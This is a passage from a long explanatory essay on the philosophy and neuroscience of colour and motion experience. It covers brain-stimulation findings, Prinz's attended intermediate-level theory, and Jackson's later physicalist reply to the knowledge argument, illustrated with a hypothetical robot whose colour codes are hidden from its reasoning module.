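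The current pushed the monkeys' answers towards the direction that those cells preferred. This is evidence that the cells contributed to the judgement, because if they had only accompanied it, the current should have made no difference, or perhaps made the monkeys worse at the task. In a longer series that the group published in 1992, the current had a significant effect in 89 of 139 experiments, and in 86 of those 89 the monkeys chose the preferred direction more often.

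This does not prove that the monkeys saw anything different, because with only two answers available, the current might have given them a tendency to choose one target. *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment* describes a later version of the task that makes this less likely. Monkeys could indicate any direction, and the current could still draw their answers towards the cells' preferred direction. The effect also depends on which cells the current reaches, so the rest of the brain does not treat all direction signals from MT alike. *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* covers 102 sites in three monkeys. In two of the animals, the current had a large effect where the cells were not sensitive to depth and little or none where they were.

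Surgeons sometimes place electrodes on a patient's brain to find the source of epileptic seizures. Murphey, Yoshor and Beauchamp studied one such patient in 2008. One electrode lay over a colour area on the underside of the brain, where blue-purple images produced the largest response. When the researchers passed a current through the electrode, the patient reported seeing a blue-purple colour.

Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017), in *Facephenes and rainbows*, studied another patient, who looked at various objects while the researchers stimulated different sites. The patient reported rainbows when they stimulated sites that had responded most to colour, and saw an illusory face, whatever the object was, when they stimulated nearby sites that had responded to faces. Apart from the rainbows and faces laid over it, the object did not change. Stimulation thus added a colour to the scene without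 altering the object's colour, which is not quite what one would expect if the site held the result of the constancy calculation for each surface.

Other researchers had found information about objects in the face region, but Schalk and colleagues found that applying current there did not change how objects looked. They concluded that information a program can read from a brain area may play no part in what the person sees. The same may be true of the hue information that Brouwer and Heeger's program found in V1 and elsewhere.

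Stimulating early visual cortex can also make people see colours, so stimulation studies do not show that colour experience belongs only to later areas. In *Color Perception Matches Selectivity in Human Early Visual Cortex* (2019), Wang, Luo and colleagues found that the colours patients saw matched those to which the stimulated cells responded most strongly. Murphey (2009) found that patients described much the same simple shapes and colours whether the current went to early or late areas, and that nobody saw a face, even when the face region was stimulated. This is hard to reconcile with the illusory faces of 2017, though patients and electrode positions differ, and a current can affect distant areas connected to the site. Together, the studies support the claim that activity in the cortex can be enough for someone to see a colour that is not in front of them, and that the colour depends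 on which cells are active.

### Calculated and real

None of this shows that colours are unreal, or that the brain makes them up. The brain also calculates motion, and it can see motion where there is none, as with the rocks by the waterfall or the two flashing lamps, yet things really do move. Colour may likewise be the brain's estimate of something outside the head, even though an electric current in the brain can make a person see it.

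The quantity the brain estimates depends more on the perceiver for colour than for motion. A physicist can define the speed of a ball without mentioning eyes. The value 0.30 in the constancy example describes the surface, since it stays the same when the lamp changes, but it does so in terms of human L and M cones. A bird with four types of cone would calculate different quantities from the same feather. This is consistent with several of the views of surface colour that Pautz compares, including the view that colours are dispositions and the view that they are physical properties of interest mainly to creatures with eyes like ours.

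Mary's story can also be told about the experience of motion. The scientist in this version has had L.M.'s condition since birth, and knows the path of every ball and every fact about area MT. If Mary learns something when she first sees red, this scientist should learn something on first seeing a ball roll. Yet motion is clearly physical, so the gap in the scientist's knowledge can't exist just because physics leaves motion out. Someone who thinks colour experience is especially hard to explain because physics has no place for redness would then need to say why seeing motion raises the same question.

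## Whether experience corresponds to a middle stage of processing, 1987 to the present

The brain calculates colour and motion in steps, and one of these steps may match what a person experiences. In *Consciousness and the Computational Mind* (1987), the linguist Ray Jackendoff proposed that experience always matches the intermediate level, the stages between the first local measurements and the recognition of objects. The philosopher Jesse Prinz later developed this intermediate-level hypothesis into a theory about attention and particular brain areas. If they are right, the look of a tomato's red corresponds to something the visual system works out after the cones respond and before the person judges that the tomato is red.

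### Marr's three stages

Jackendoff took his account of vision from David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) described how a visual system could get from an image to an object in three stages. Suppose someone looks at a mug. The primal sketch marks where brightness changes in the image, as short edges, bars and blobs. The 2½-D sketch gives the rough distance and slope of each visible patch of surface, so it leaves out the back of the mug. The 3-D model describes the mug's shape relative to the mug itself, for example as an upright cylinder with a handle on its side. If the viewer walks round the table, the 2½-D sketch keeps changing while the 3-D model stays the same, which makes the 3-D model useful for recognising the mug.

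Jackendoff asked which of these stages supplies the contents of experience, and he answered largely from introspection, as Marchi and Romano explain in *Syntactic Structures and the Conscious Awareness of Language Experience* (2014). People looking at a mug experience bounded surfaces from where they are, which matches the 2½-D sketch. They don't experience a scatter of edges, as in the primal sketch, or a mug seen from no particular side, as in the 3-D model. Jackendoff argued similarly about music and language. Someone listening to a sentence hears words and phrases in a particular voice, not a stream of unsorted sound or a bare meaning.

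Marr's stages mainly concern shape, but the argument extends to colour and motion. Surfaces keep roughly the same apparent colour when a change of lamp alters the cone responses, so experience does not simply follow those responses. Experience is also more specific than the category "red", which covers both a tomato and a brick, although a person looking at them sees two different shades. In the case of motion, each side of the moving diamond gave a misleading local measurement, but people see the whole diamond move to the right. The concept of rolling applies to a ball whichever way it goes, but people always see it roll in a particular direction.

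This makes a good case that experience includes intermediate contents, but it is less clear that it includes only those. People can often see both that a wall is white all over and that half of it is in shadow, so they seem to be aware of the differences in light that colour constancy discounts.

### Evidence from flicker and brain injury

In *A neurofunctional theory of visual consciousness* (2000) and the book *The Conscious Brain* (2012), Prinz looked for the intermediate level in the brain. He placed local measurements in V1 and recognition in later areas, especially in the temporal lobe. Kemmerer (2015), in *Are we ever aware of concepts?*, lists Prinz's candidates for the intermediate level as V2, V3, V3A, V4, V5, V6 and V7, which include the areas most closely linked to seeing colour and motion.

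When two colours alternate very quickly, people see one fused colour, but early visual cortex still responds to the two colours separately. In *Does Consciousness Outstrip Sensation?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), Prinz cites two studies of this effect and concludes that fusion happens at the intermediate level. He similarly argues that activity in V3 might explain why people fail to notice their own blinks, whereas activity in V1 cannot. These findings show that V1 can register a difference that the person does not experience, though V1 may still contribute to experience.

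Prinz argues against placing experience at the high level of visual processing. Many cells there respond in the same way whatever an object's size or position, and whether it faces left or right, but people see those differences. A single high-level cell may also respond to a whole face, although anyone looking at a face can attend to just the nose.

The hypothesis also predicts the effects of brain injuries. Damage at the intermediate level should remove some part of visual experience, as it did for L.M. and for people with cerebral achromatopsia. Damage at the high level should prevent recognition but leave experience in place. This seems to happen in associative agnosia, where patients can draw an object accurately but cannot say what it is. Severe damage to V1 causes blindness, as one would expect if V1 supplies the later areas. But Marchi and Romano note that some people with this kind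 of blindness still have visual hallucinations and mental images. Prinz's explanation is that high-level areas can activate intermediate ones without input from V1.

### What attention adds

Experience requires more than an intermediate representation. Experiments show that the brain can process an image all the way to recognition without the person being aware of it. Prinz therefore added that the person must attend to the representation, and he defined attention as the process that makes a representation available to working memory, the short-term store that people use for reasoning and report. The representation only has to be available, so someone can experience a brief flash and never think about it again. Prinz called this the Attended Intermediate-level Representation (AIR) theory. *Emotions Represent Evaluative Properties Unconsciously* (2024) still describes it as one of four influential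 theories of consciousness.

An experiment by David Soto and colleagues suggests that information can be in working memory without any experience, which looks like a counterexample to Prinz's view. The researchers showed participants a tilted pattern, masked so that they did not see it, and the participants could still use its tilt to guess which way a second, visible pattern had turned relative to it. Prinz replied that the tilt was in a different, more fragile store. Mole (2013), in a review of *The Conscious Brain*, explains that Prinz can say this because he identifies working memory with one particular system in the brain, not with any memory that guides decisions. Different interventions disrupt the two stores, which is independent evidence that they are distinct. But Prinz then needs to explain why availability to one store produces experience when availability to the other does not.

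Prinz also proposed that attention makes cells at the intermediate level fire in step at gamma frequencies (above about 30 cycles per second). Kemmerer, who is sympathetic to the theory, thinks this part does not fit the data. Gamma activity in intermediate areas does not reliably follow what people report seeing, and it increases in high-level areas too, which Prinz says do not contribute directly to experience.

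### Whether people also experience concepts

Prinz and Kemmerer hold that people never experience concepts or thoughts, only the images, inner speech and feelings that come with them. Kemmerer's main argument is that concepts are general, while experiences are specific. A person can think of a door as red without having an exact shade in mind, but seeing a red door always involves seeing an exact shade. He also cites cells in the anterior temporal lobes that respond to almost any picture of a certain famous person, such as Jennifer Aniston. People with damage there may fail to recognise her, but they still see her face. Kemmerer concludes that these cells let people recognise her without adding anything to the experience.

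McClelland and Bayne (2016), in *Concepts, contents, and consciousness*, reply to the argument from brain damage that people who lose the ability to see colour or motion still see objects, yet nobody infers that colour and motion are not part of normal visual experience. Similarly, recognising a face might be part of how it normally looks, even though people can see faces without recognising them. They answer the argument about generality by noting that a muffin can contain blueberries without being made only of blueberries. In the same way, perhaps nobody can experience redness in general by itself, but someone who sees an exact shade may also see it as red.

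These replies show that Kemmerer's conclusions do not follow, but not that they are false. People with achromatopsia say that the world looks grey, so their experience has clearly changed. But the two sides dispute whether Aniston's face looks different to someone who has stopped recognising it.

Bayne had argued that patients with agnosia have incomplete experiences, because knowing what an object is changes how it looks. Many people have noticed such a change when a puzzling picture suddenly makes sense. Prinz agrees that the experience changes but gives sensory explanations. The viewer may turn the picture in imagination, see a dark patch as background, feel pleased and silently name the object. Prinz says there is no clear case of understanding changing an experience without any sensory change, so the simplest theory is that experience is entirely sensory. This appeal to simplicity is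 fair, but if understanding always brings sensory changes with it, comparing experiences with and without understanding could not reveal a separate contribution from understanding, even if there were one.

McClelland and Bayne also object that AIR excludes concepts only by stipulation. The claim that attention produces experience does not explain why people should experience only intermediate representations, unless they can attend to nothing else. Prinz thinks people can attend only to these representations. When they look at a display, an odd item can stand out and a cue can draw their attention to one place, but he finds no clear counterpart of these effects for thoughts. McClelland and Bayne find it plausible that attention can act on other states too. Experiments could help to resolve this disagreement, unlike the one between conflicting introspective reports. *Phenomenal Holism and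 Cognitive Phenomenology* (2021) describes philosophers as still divided over whether conscious thought has a character of its own.

Intentions pose a similar problem. Mylopoulos (2015), in *Conscious intention*, gives the example of someone who notices the milk has run out and decides to go to the shop later. The person can report this intention and plan the day around it, apparently without picturing the trip or putting it into words. Even if the person did picture the trip, the picture would not distinguish intending to go from merely wanting to go. Prinz distinguishes some attitudes by the emotions that accompany them, but the same emotions can accompany an intention and a desire.

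Prinz could say instead that intentions are never conscious. He cites an experiment in which a magnetic pulse to the brain, delivered after people had moved, changed their judgements of when they had decided to move. Mylopoulos answers that people can misjudge when they formed an intention and still be right that they formed one. This is a serious objection to Prinz's claim that all consciousness is perceptual, but one could give up that claim and still accept the hypothesis for colour and motion.

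### Feedback, bananas and a dress

Marr's stages follow one another in order, but signals in the brain also travel back from later areas to earlier ones. A cell in V1 may respond to a local edge and, a moment later, to information returning from V4. Marchi and Romano accept that the visual areas do not form a strict hierarchy, but think one can still sort them by the kind of information they process. According to *Understanding visual consciousness in autism spectrum disorders*, Victor Lamme, whose theory of consciousness gives returning signals a central role, also places the contents of experience at the stage where features are combined into objects. Feedback therefore makes the intermediate level harder to locate in the brain, but it does not refute the claim that experience corresponds to that level.

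Some of this feedback seems to affect apparent colour. In 2006, Thorsten Hansen and colleagues reported an experiment in which people adjusted pictures of fruit until they looked grey. People made the banana slightly blue, as if to cancel a yellow tinge. The effect depends on recognising the banana, which happens at the high level. Kemmerer thinks people experience the effect of such knowledge on the colour, but not the knowledge itself. That is consistent with the intermediate-level hypothesis, provided that the intermediate level can use information from later stages.

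In a photograph that spread online in February 2015, a dress looked blue and black to some people and white and gold to others, even on the same screen. The usual explanation is that the photograph gives few clues about the lighting. If the visual system treats the dress as standing in bluish shadow, it discounts the blue and the dress looks white and gold. If it treats the light as yellowish, the dress looks blue and black. The real dress was blue and black, but many people who learned this still saw white and gold, so the colours they saw apparently depended on how their visual systems allowed for the light rather than on what they believed about the dress. This fits well with the hypothesis that experience corresponds to a middle stage of processing, because the difference seems to arise after the cone responses and before any judgement about the dress.

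### How far colour is "mid-pipeline"

Calling colour "mid-pipeline" means that the colour people experience is a result from somewhere between the input to vision and its final product. This is true of some aspects of colour vision but not others.

| Aspect of colour vision | Where it seems to arise |
|---|---|
| Differences between cone responses | Retina |
| Fusion of rapidly alternating colours | After V1, on Prinz's reading |
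| Hues arranged by how similar they look | V4 and VO1, more clearly than V1 |
| Colour constancy | Several stages, starting in the retina |
| Effect of an object's usual colour | V2 to V4, after learning |
| Sorting shades into named categories | Probably later stages |

The apparent colour of a surface thus depends on both early and late steps. It would be more accurate to say that the calculation is largely complete by the middle stages than that it happens there.

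Researchers disagree about which level colour belongs to. *Sensory Processing Across Conscious and Nonconscious Brain States* (2018) describes a scheme in which a single feature such as colour is low-level, a whole visual object is intermediate, and an object that one can see, hear and touch is high-level. Processing a low-level feature may still involve several areas of the cortex, which for motion include V1, V2, V3 and V5. Some of the same areas are intermediate in Prinz's scheme, so the two schemes could give different labels to the same brain activity.

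The hypothesis is empty if "intermediate" just means "whatever matches experience". For shape, Marr defined the 2½-D sketch by its role in getting from an image to an object, so if Jackendoff was right that experience matches it, that was a discovery. Colour has no equally standard series of stages. For taste, according to Mole, Prinz has to rely on anatomy, because scientists know little about what the brain represents at each stage. A testable version for colour would be that apparent colour follows brain activity that already allows for the lighting but still distinguishes shades within a named category. Brouwer and Heeger's results for V4 support part of this, but they used only one kind of lighting.

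### Which states, but not why

Mole distinguishes two readings of Prinz's claim about the intermediate level. On the modest reading, intermediate representations are the ones people normally experience, and attention explains why they experience them. On the ambitious reading, being intermediate is part of what makes a representation an experience. A report from a young man with schizophrenia is evidence against the ambitious reading. He described what he saw as "literally made up of hundreds of pieces" that he had to put together like a jigsaw. If his description was accurate, people can experience contents that are too fragmentary to count as intermediate.

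But Prinz seems to need the ambitious reading to deal with GY, a man whose blindsight lets him respond to some things he says he does not see. Experiments suggest that GY can attend to such things. Prinz suggests that GY may lack proper intermediate representations of them, which would explain the missing experience only if being intermediate matters in itself. Mole thinks Prinz should drop this reply and keep the modest reading.

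On either reading, the hypothesis would settle which states people experience and where researchers should look for the experience of red, but it would not explain why any state comes with experience. Mary could learn the whole theory in her black-and-white room, and one can conceive of a zombie with attended intermediate representations as easily as any other zombie. Prinz accepts that there is an explanatory gap between experience and physical descriptions, but in *A Neurofunctional Theory of Consciousness* (2010) he warns against treating what Chalmers called the "hard problem" as the only problem about consciousness.

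Prinz nevertheless thinks that a physicalist can answer the knowledge argument. Unlike Loar and Balog, he denies that people have phenomenal concepts. He thinks they know what an experience is like by pointing to it mentally, using the mechanisms that control attention in working memory to pick out a state they are in. In her room, Mary cannot point to an experience of red because she is not having one. She can when she sees the tomato, but the state she points to may be a brain state her lectures had already described. Barberis presents this as an attempt to answer the argument without phenomenal concepts. Prinz does not discuss zombies directly in *The Conscious Brain*, but suggests that readers can extend his reply to them.

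Mental pointing fits the paint chart example, in which a person may know an exact shade only while looking at it. It also explains why a lecture cannot give Mary what she gains, since no lecture can direct her attention to a state she is not in. But a person could presumably point in this way to any state that attention can reach, so the explanation does not depend on experience being at the intermediate level. It also faces a version of the difficulty Levine raised for phenomenal concepts. A brain mechanism can select a state for further processing without anyone becoming aware of what that state is like, so Prinz still has to explain why selecting this one makes Mary aware of how red looks.

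## Why a calculated signal might seem simple, from Jackson's change of mind in 1998

Red does not look like the result of a calculation, so a physicalist who thinks it is one has to explain why it seems so simple. Frank Jackson proposed an explanation after he gave up the knowledge argument, his own argument against physicalism. In 1982 he had defended the view that qualia have no physical effects. As he told Garvey (2011), in *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist*, he came to see this defence as "a triumph of philosophical ingenuity over common sense". For a while he was sure the knowledge argument went wrong somewhere but could not say where.

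### Motion from a list of positions

In "Postscript on Qualia", published in 1998, Jackson compared redness with motion. Suppose a list gives a ball's position at every moment: 1 metre from a wall at one second past noon, 2 metres at two seconds past, and so on. From the list, anyone can work out that the ball is moving away from the wall at 1 metre per second. According to the at-at theory of motion, moving is just being at different places at different times, so the list leaves out nothing about the ball's motion. But perhaps a moving ball also has an intrinsic property, which it has in itself at each moment and which explains why its position changes. If such a property exists and plays the roles we associate with motion, then that property is motion, and nobody could deduce everything about it from the list.

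Jackson thought that the concept of motion does not settle which of these is right, because the answer depends on what our world contains. He came to think the same about experience. He thought that in some possible worlds no physical description would allow anyone to deduce how red looks, but he now believed that a full enough description of our world would, although it seems otherwise.

The comparison makes his new position intelligible but gives little reason to accept it. Anyone can see how a ball's positions at different times make up its motion, but nobody has shown how facts about neurons account for the look of red. The comparison also concerns the ball's motion, not the experience of seeing it move. Jackson therefore needed a separate reason to think that the deduction is possible in our world.

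### What caused Mary's new belief

Jackson's reason concerned evidence. People know what seeing red is like, even with their eyes shut, because seeing red has left a trace in their memory. A false memory trace would serve just as well, he added, so it was always a mistake to say that only someone who has seen red can know what it is like. He then proposed a rough rule that people's opinions should not go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. Physical causes alone explain how Mary comes to know what red is like when she sees the tomato, so by this rule she should not conclude that she has discovered anything non-physical.

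Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it undermines a belief by explaining why people would hold it whether or not it was true. Suppose someone trusts a horoscope only because its wording is vague enough to fit anybody. They would trust it even if the stars had no influence on human life. This explanation takes away their reason for thinking that the stars have an influence, though it does not prove that they have none.

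Jackson no longer thought that his comparison with two newspapers could defend the view that qualia have no effects. Someone who reads about a match in one newspaper can infer that the other reported it too, but only because newspapers have affected them in the past, which is how they know that one match causes both reports. If qualia have no effects, they could never have given anyone such knowledge.

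The rule is too rough. The belief that 7 is prime has physical causes, and the number 7 is not one of them, but few people would give up the belief for that reason. Jackson could limit the rule to beliefs about how the world happens to be. He also admitted that the rule is of little use when the best theory of a belief's causes is close to the question under discussion. Dualists who think non-physical experiences act on the brain will say this is such a case, and Jackson simply stated that they are wrong.

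### Complicated information at a glance

If Mary learns nothing beyond physics, it is puzzling that nearly everyone thinks she does. Jackson traced this to the unusual way she gets her information. Learning about relations and functional roles normally takes work. A traveller who lands in Chicago cannot tell at a glance whether the weather is typical for the time of year, and finding out that a drug slows the progress of AIDS requires information from many sources. Intrinsic properties are usually easier to detect. One look shows that an object is round, but it takes longer to establish that it is the second largest in the room. According to Jackson, colour experience gives people complicated relational information as quickly as they see that something is round. The information therefore seems to be about a simple intrinsic property, and because physics describes no such property that fits,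 the property seems non-physical.

Jackson gave an example from evolution in *Mind and Illusion*. If colour vision evolved to help animals find food, it detects something that edible things have in common and that distinguishes them from the forest behind them. This common feature is a complicated fact about reflected light, which a scientist would need many measurements to discover but an animal can detect just by looking.

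In 1998 Jackson said that the information was about events inside the perceiver, but in his later paper he said it was about the perceiver's surroundings. The later view fits the science of colour vision better, since much of the brain's calculation serves colour constancy.

Speed cannot be the whole explanation. People also recognise a friend's face at a glance, using a great deal of hidden processing, yet nobody thinks that faces are non-physical. One difference is that someone looking at a face can go on to examine the eyes and nose, whereas an even patch of red has no parts that would show what makes it look red. Colour therefore probably seems simple partly because people cannot take the result of the processing apart.

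### Redness as something represented

Jackson combined this diagnosis with representationalism, the view that to have an experience is to represent things as being a certain way. Pautz, in *How Does Colour Experience Represent the World?*, introduces the view with a person who has Charles Bonnet syndrome, which causes vivid hallucinations, and who seems to see a tomato when nothing red and round is there. Believers in sense-data, who once included Jackson, would say the person is aware of a mental image that really is red and round. Representationalists say the person is only in a state that represents something red and round, much as people can believe in fairies although there are none. This gives physicalists an answer to Mitchell Porter, who insisted that when someone dreams of a green object, something real must be green.

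Jackson's main evidence was what people notice when they attend to their experiences. Someone who tries to examine their experience of a tomato finds the redness and roundness of the tomato, not some further quality of the experience. He concluded that the knowledge argument confuses a property of an experience with a property that the experience represents something else as having. If redness seems to have no place in physics, a physicalist can say that nothing has that property.

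Jackson still had to explain how seeing a red ball differs from believing that one is there. He listed five features of seeing that belief lacks. Vision represents many things at once, including colour, shape, position and motion. It also represents them inseparably. Nobody can see an object's shape without seeing it as having some colour, if only black, white or grey, whereas a sentence can describe the shape alone. Vision represents the ball directly, not through something else such as words on a page. It represents the ball as the thing affecting the viewer's eyes. Finally, it influences beliefs without being one, so two lines can look unequal to someone who knows they are equal.

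Jackson claimed that any state with all these features will automatically have a feel. He pointed out that a reader who pictures a goal from a written account has to add the size of the player, the place on the field, the colour of the shirt and so on. This makes it plausible that images need such detail, but not that the detail is enough for experience. An engineer could presumably build a robot with states that have all five features, and people would still ask whether it felt anything.

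On this account, Mary enters a new kind of representational state when she sees the tomato, and knowing what the state is like means being able to recognise, remember and imagine it. That is the ability reply of Nemirow and Lewis, though Jackson said he could not see how anyone could know it was right without representationalism. Jackson also used representationalism to answer Loar's point that Mary can think "seeing red is like this". In his view, her experience has no property for "this" to pick out.

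Jackson still thought that if physicalism is true, the facts about experience must follow from the physical facts by reason alone, so he did not adopt the more popular reply that Mary learns an old fact through a new concept. He compared this to the temperature of a gas. Part of the concept of temperature is that it is whatever produces certain effects. Without that, scientists who found that moving molecules produce those effects would have no grounds for saying that the gas is hot. They could equally say that it contains fast molecules and has no temperature. But his view makes his task harder than that of physicalists who use phenomenal concepts, because he has to hold that someone with enough time and intelligence could deduce what seeing red is like.

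### A robot with sealed colour codes

The AI researcher Gary Drescher explained a similar idea in his book *Good and Real* (2006) using gensyms, which are symbols in the programming language Lisp. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Gary Drescher, July 18, 2016* (2016) summarises the idea. A program can check whether two gensyms are the same symbol, but it can find no parts or other properties in them. Drescher suggested that the brain handles sensations in a similar way. In his theory, a person becomes conscious of a sensation when an internal memory system, which he called the Cartesian Camcorder, records it and other parts of the brain "watch" the recording. The recording might register that two sensations differ without registering how the brain computed either of them. On Drescher's account, people cannot describe red because they have too little access to their own brains,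 and not, as they usually suppose, because they have private access to something that science cannot reach. A scientist with the right instruments could find out more.

People can tell whether two colours are the same, but they can also say that orange is closer to red than to blue. Drescher's idea can allow for this if the symbols also carry information about how similar the colours are. A hypothetical robot shows how this might work. Its perception module receives L and M signals from a camera, divides each by the corresponding signal from a white patch, and takes the difference between the results. It then sends a code to a separate reasoning module, which does the robot's thinking and talking.

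| Object | L after division | M after division | L − M | Code sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | A |
| Orange | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | B |
| Leaf | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 | C |

The reasoning module can only check whether two of these codes are the same and measure how far apart they are. The distance is 0.10 between A and B, and 0.40 between A and C. The module cannot read any of the numbers in the table.

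Someone shows the robot a tomato and asks what colour it is. The robot says "red", the word it has learned to use for code A. If the lamp turns reddish, dividing by the white patch's signals cancels the change, so the robot receives code A again and says that the colour is the same. If asked how it knows that the tomato is red, it can say only that the tomato looks red. If asked what red is like, it can say only that red is more like orange than like green. It can say more about shapes, because the reasoning module receives them as lists of corners. For example, it can explain that a square has four equal sides.

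Now the robot reads a complete manual of its own design and learns that its perception module calculates 0.30 for ripe tomatoes and then sends code A. But it cannot find 0.30 in the code itself, so the number and the code seem to be two things that go together rather than one thing described twice. It may wonder whether other robots receive A from leaves and C from tomatoes, as Locke wondered about violets and marigolds. If it had seen only grey objects before, reading the manual would not have put code A into its reasoning module. Seeing its first tomato would, and the robot would probably announce that it had just learned what red looks like.

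### From "not obviously physical" to "not physical"

So far the robot has no reason to say that red is non-physical. Hidden workings explain why red does not seem physical, but they do not by themselves explain why it seems non-physical. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, makes this objection to every theory that relies on hidden workings. In 1968 David Armstrong had compared introspection to a stage trick in which a cloth hides a woman's head and the audience seems to see a headless woman. Chalmers answers that someone whose head is hidden, for example behind another person, often does not look headless. Similarly, people who do not know how a computer runs its programs do not usually suppose that the programs are non-physical.

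Chalmers credits Derk Pereboom and others with a way to fill the gap that he finds promising. A visual system benefits from tracking which objects affect it in the same way, and the simplest method is to represent them as sharing some basic quality. In the robot's model of the world, the tomato then has a position, a shape and A. Its physics textbook covers position and shape but not A. If the robot trusts its model, it will conclude that the textbook has left out a property of the tomato. This matches Jackson's diagnosis, since the robot mistakes the result of a calculation for a simple property of a surface.

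The explanation must also account for why beliefs don't seem mysterious in the way colours do. People know what they believe without knowing how their brains store it, yet few think that believing Paris is the capital of France has an indescribable quality. In "A Case Where Access Implies Qualia?" (2000), Andy Clark stressed that perceivers know directly which sense they are using, such as sight rather than smell, and argued that a being with this access will think its experiences have qualities. Chalmers objects that people know just as directly whether they believe something or want it. *Perceptual consciousness, access to modality and skill theories* keeps Clark's link between access and feel, but argues that the skills people use in perceiving give them access to perceptual properties in general, not only to which sense they are using. Explaining colour seems to require some such extension,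 because knowing that one is seeing does not distinguish red from green. Another possible answer is that a belief has parts a person can describe, such as Paris and being a capital, whereas the robot's code A has none.

### Why a brain might work this way

An engineer could have given the robot access to its own calculations. Schwarz (2019), in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, gives a reason why evolution would not have done the same for us. The same activity in the eye can have different causes. A red surface under white light may produce the same signals as a white surface under red light, and an oddly shaped stick the same signals as a snake. What an animal should conclude therefore depends on what it already knows. If it left a snake-like stick in the grass and comes back to check, it should conclude that the shape it sees is the stick.

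Schwarz argues that the brain solves this problem as AI systems often do, by adding sensor variables to its model of the world. A sensor variable is an extra entry whose value depends directly on the incoming signal. Suppose a signal sets one of these variables to R, and only a red surface in white light or a white surface in red light could have caused it. If both would produce R equally often, and the system initially treats the red surface as nine times as probable, it should then be 90% confident that the surface is red. In a photographer's darkroom, where it expects red light, it might be 90% confident that the surface is white. In both cases it is certain of R. This would explain why people can doubt whether a tomato is red but hardly ever doubt how it looks to them.

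The brain could in theory record the physical details of each signal instead of using a special variable, but simpler animals cannot represent chemical events in their own receptors, and there would be too many details to manage anyway. In Schwarz's example, an eye with a million receptors that each distinguish ten kinds of light has 10^1,000,000 possible patterns of activity. The visual system has to compress these patterns into features such as edges and colours, and Schwarz thinks these features set the sensor variables.

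No physical description of the world implies or rules out the value R. A system with such a variable could therefore suppose that all the physical facts are as they are and still treat R as an open question. That would explain why it seems possible to know everything physical without knowing how red looks, and why zombies seem conceivable. Unlike the phenomenal-concept reply, this explanation depends on how perception works rather than on a special concept, so it applies to creatures without language. But it is an argument about good design, not a finding about the brain. Schwarz supports it by saying that evolution will not have missed any opportunities, but evolution often produces designs that fall short of the best.

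### Illusionism

Some physicalists conclude that experience only seems to have qualia, a view that Keith Frankish named illusionism in 2016. Illusionists agree that people see tomatoes, feel pain in the everyday sense and sincerely report how things look to them, but deny that these states have the private, indescribable qualities that introspection seems to reveal. Daniel Dennett, the best-known defender of such a view, compared qualia with the cuteness of babies. Cuteness seems to be a simple property of the baby, but it reflects the adult's own readiness to cuddle and protect it. In Dennett's view, people similarly believe that qualia cause their judgements about how things look, when in fact the judgements lead them to believe in qualia. He also argued that once the brain has detected a colour, it does not need to translate the result into an inner medium that is actually coloured.

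Jackson also wrote of an illusion, but he put the main error in a different place. Frankish holds that introspection misrepresents the experience, whereas Jackson thought the experience may misrepresent the tomato, and that philosophers then make things worse by treating the redness as a property of the experience. He also thought experiences really do have a feel, made up of the five features he listed. He was not sure that colour experience is mistaken at all. He told Garvey he believed in the illusion on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. On other days he thought that something that looks red is represented as strikingly similar to blood, strikingly different from the sky, more like pink things than black ones, and so on. The surfaces of objects might really stand in such relations.

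Schwarz takes a position between the two. He imagines a purely physical community whose members say a certain sentence whenever a burnt finger sets their sensor variables to a certain value. If a member named Bob burns his finger and says the sentence, Schwarz would call it true, because Bob is in the state for which it is appropriate. In a stricter sense, the sentence is neither true nor false, because it does not describe the physical world as being any particular way. Schwarz thinks "I am feeling pain" works roughly this way, so his theory does not require anyone to deny that people feel pain.

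### How to represent a quality that nothing has

Critics of Jackson say that he has only moved the problem of redness from the experience to what the experience represents. *Does representationalism undermine the knowledge argument?* describes his reply as combining two claims, that experiences are just representational states and that physics can explain representation. A critic can accept the first claim and still say that Mary, in her room, knew that other people's experiences represent tomatoes as red but did not know what quality redness is.

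The simplest physical theory of representation, on which a brain state represents whatever normally causes it, makes this objection easier to answer. Reflectances normally cause colour experiences, so the redness that people represent would be a reflectance, and Mary could learn all about it. But Pautz objects that similarities between colours do not match similarities between reflectances. Blue looks more like purple than like green, but the typical reflectance of a blue object is, if anything, closer to that of a green object. Similarly, two chemicals with very different structures can both smell of citrus, while a third, closer in structure to one of them, smells of mint. The similarities that people notice seem to come from the brain's responses.

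This is a problem for Jackson's view that looking red represents similarities between surfaces. He told Garvey that if physicists did not find those similarities, he would call colour a useful illusion. But then he has to explain how brains represent a quality that nothing has, which is the problem Brian Cutter raised about a colourless world. Chalmers describes a possible answer based on Richard Hall's idea of dummy properties. A system can represent objects as sharing some simple quality even if no such quality exists. The robot's code A does this. It marks tomatoes as alike and different from leaves, and the robot's model treats A as a quality, but the code works even if there is no quality of "A-ness". Critics will reply that red has a look and a dummy property does not. An illusionist would answer that seeming to have a look is part of a dummy property's role.

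### Whether explaining a belief refutes it

People would still believe in tomatoes after a neuroscientist explained how the brain produces that belief. The full explanation includes tomatoes, since they reflect the light that starts the process. According to the debunking argument, however, the full explanation of the belief in non-physical qualia does not include them.

Chalmers points out that an explanation can leave out something that plays a part in what it explains. For example, one can explain what a person does in terms of computations without mentioning the neurons that carry them out. If experience were non-physical and carried out some computation that affected the brain, scientists could likewise describe the computation without mentioning experience. Russellian monists, who connect experience with the hidden nature of physical things, could say something similar. In *The Hard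 Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, White (2021) generalises the point. Each of the main views about consciousness can explain why people report that it is puzzling, and White argues that we cannot tell which of these explanations is correct.

A successful simulation of a brain would count against views on which experience changes what happens in the brain, but not against Russellian monism. Jackson told Garvey that physics may well leave us ignorant of the fundamental nature of things, but that pains would hurt just as much if this hidden nature were different and all the physics stayed the same. A Russellian monist would deny that, and no experiment could compare the two cases. Jackson can only argue that hidden natures don't help explain why anyone believes in qualia, so the belief is not evidence about those natures.

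### A puzzled robot that feels nothing

The robot with sealed codes might say everything described above without having any experience. Dualists can therefore accept the whole explanation of why people are puzzled and add that people, unlike the robot, are puzzled about something real. Chalmers allows that zombies might make similar judgements about a "special" property they cannot explain, though he thinks genuine beliefs about experience depend on having experience.

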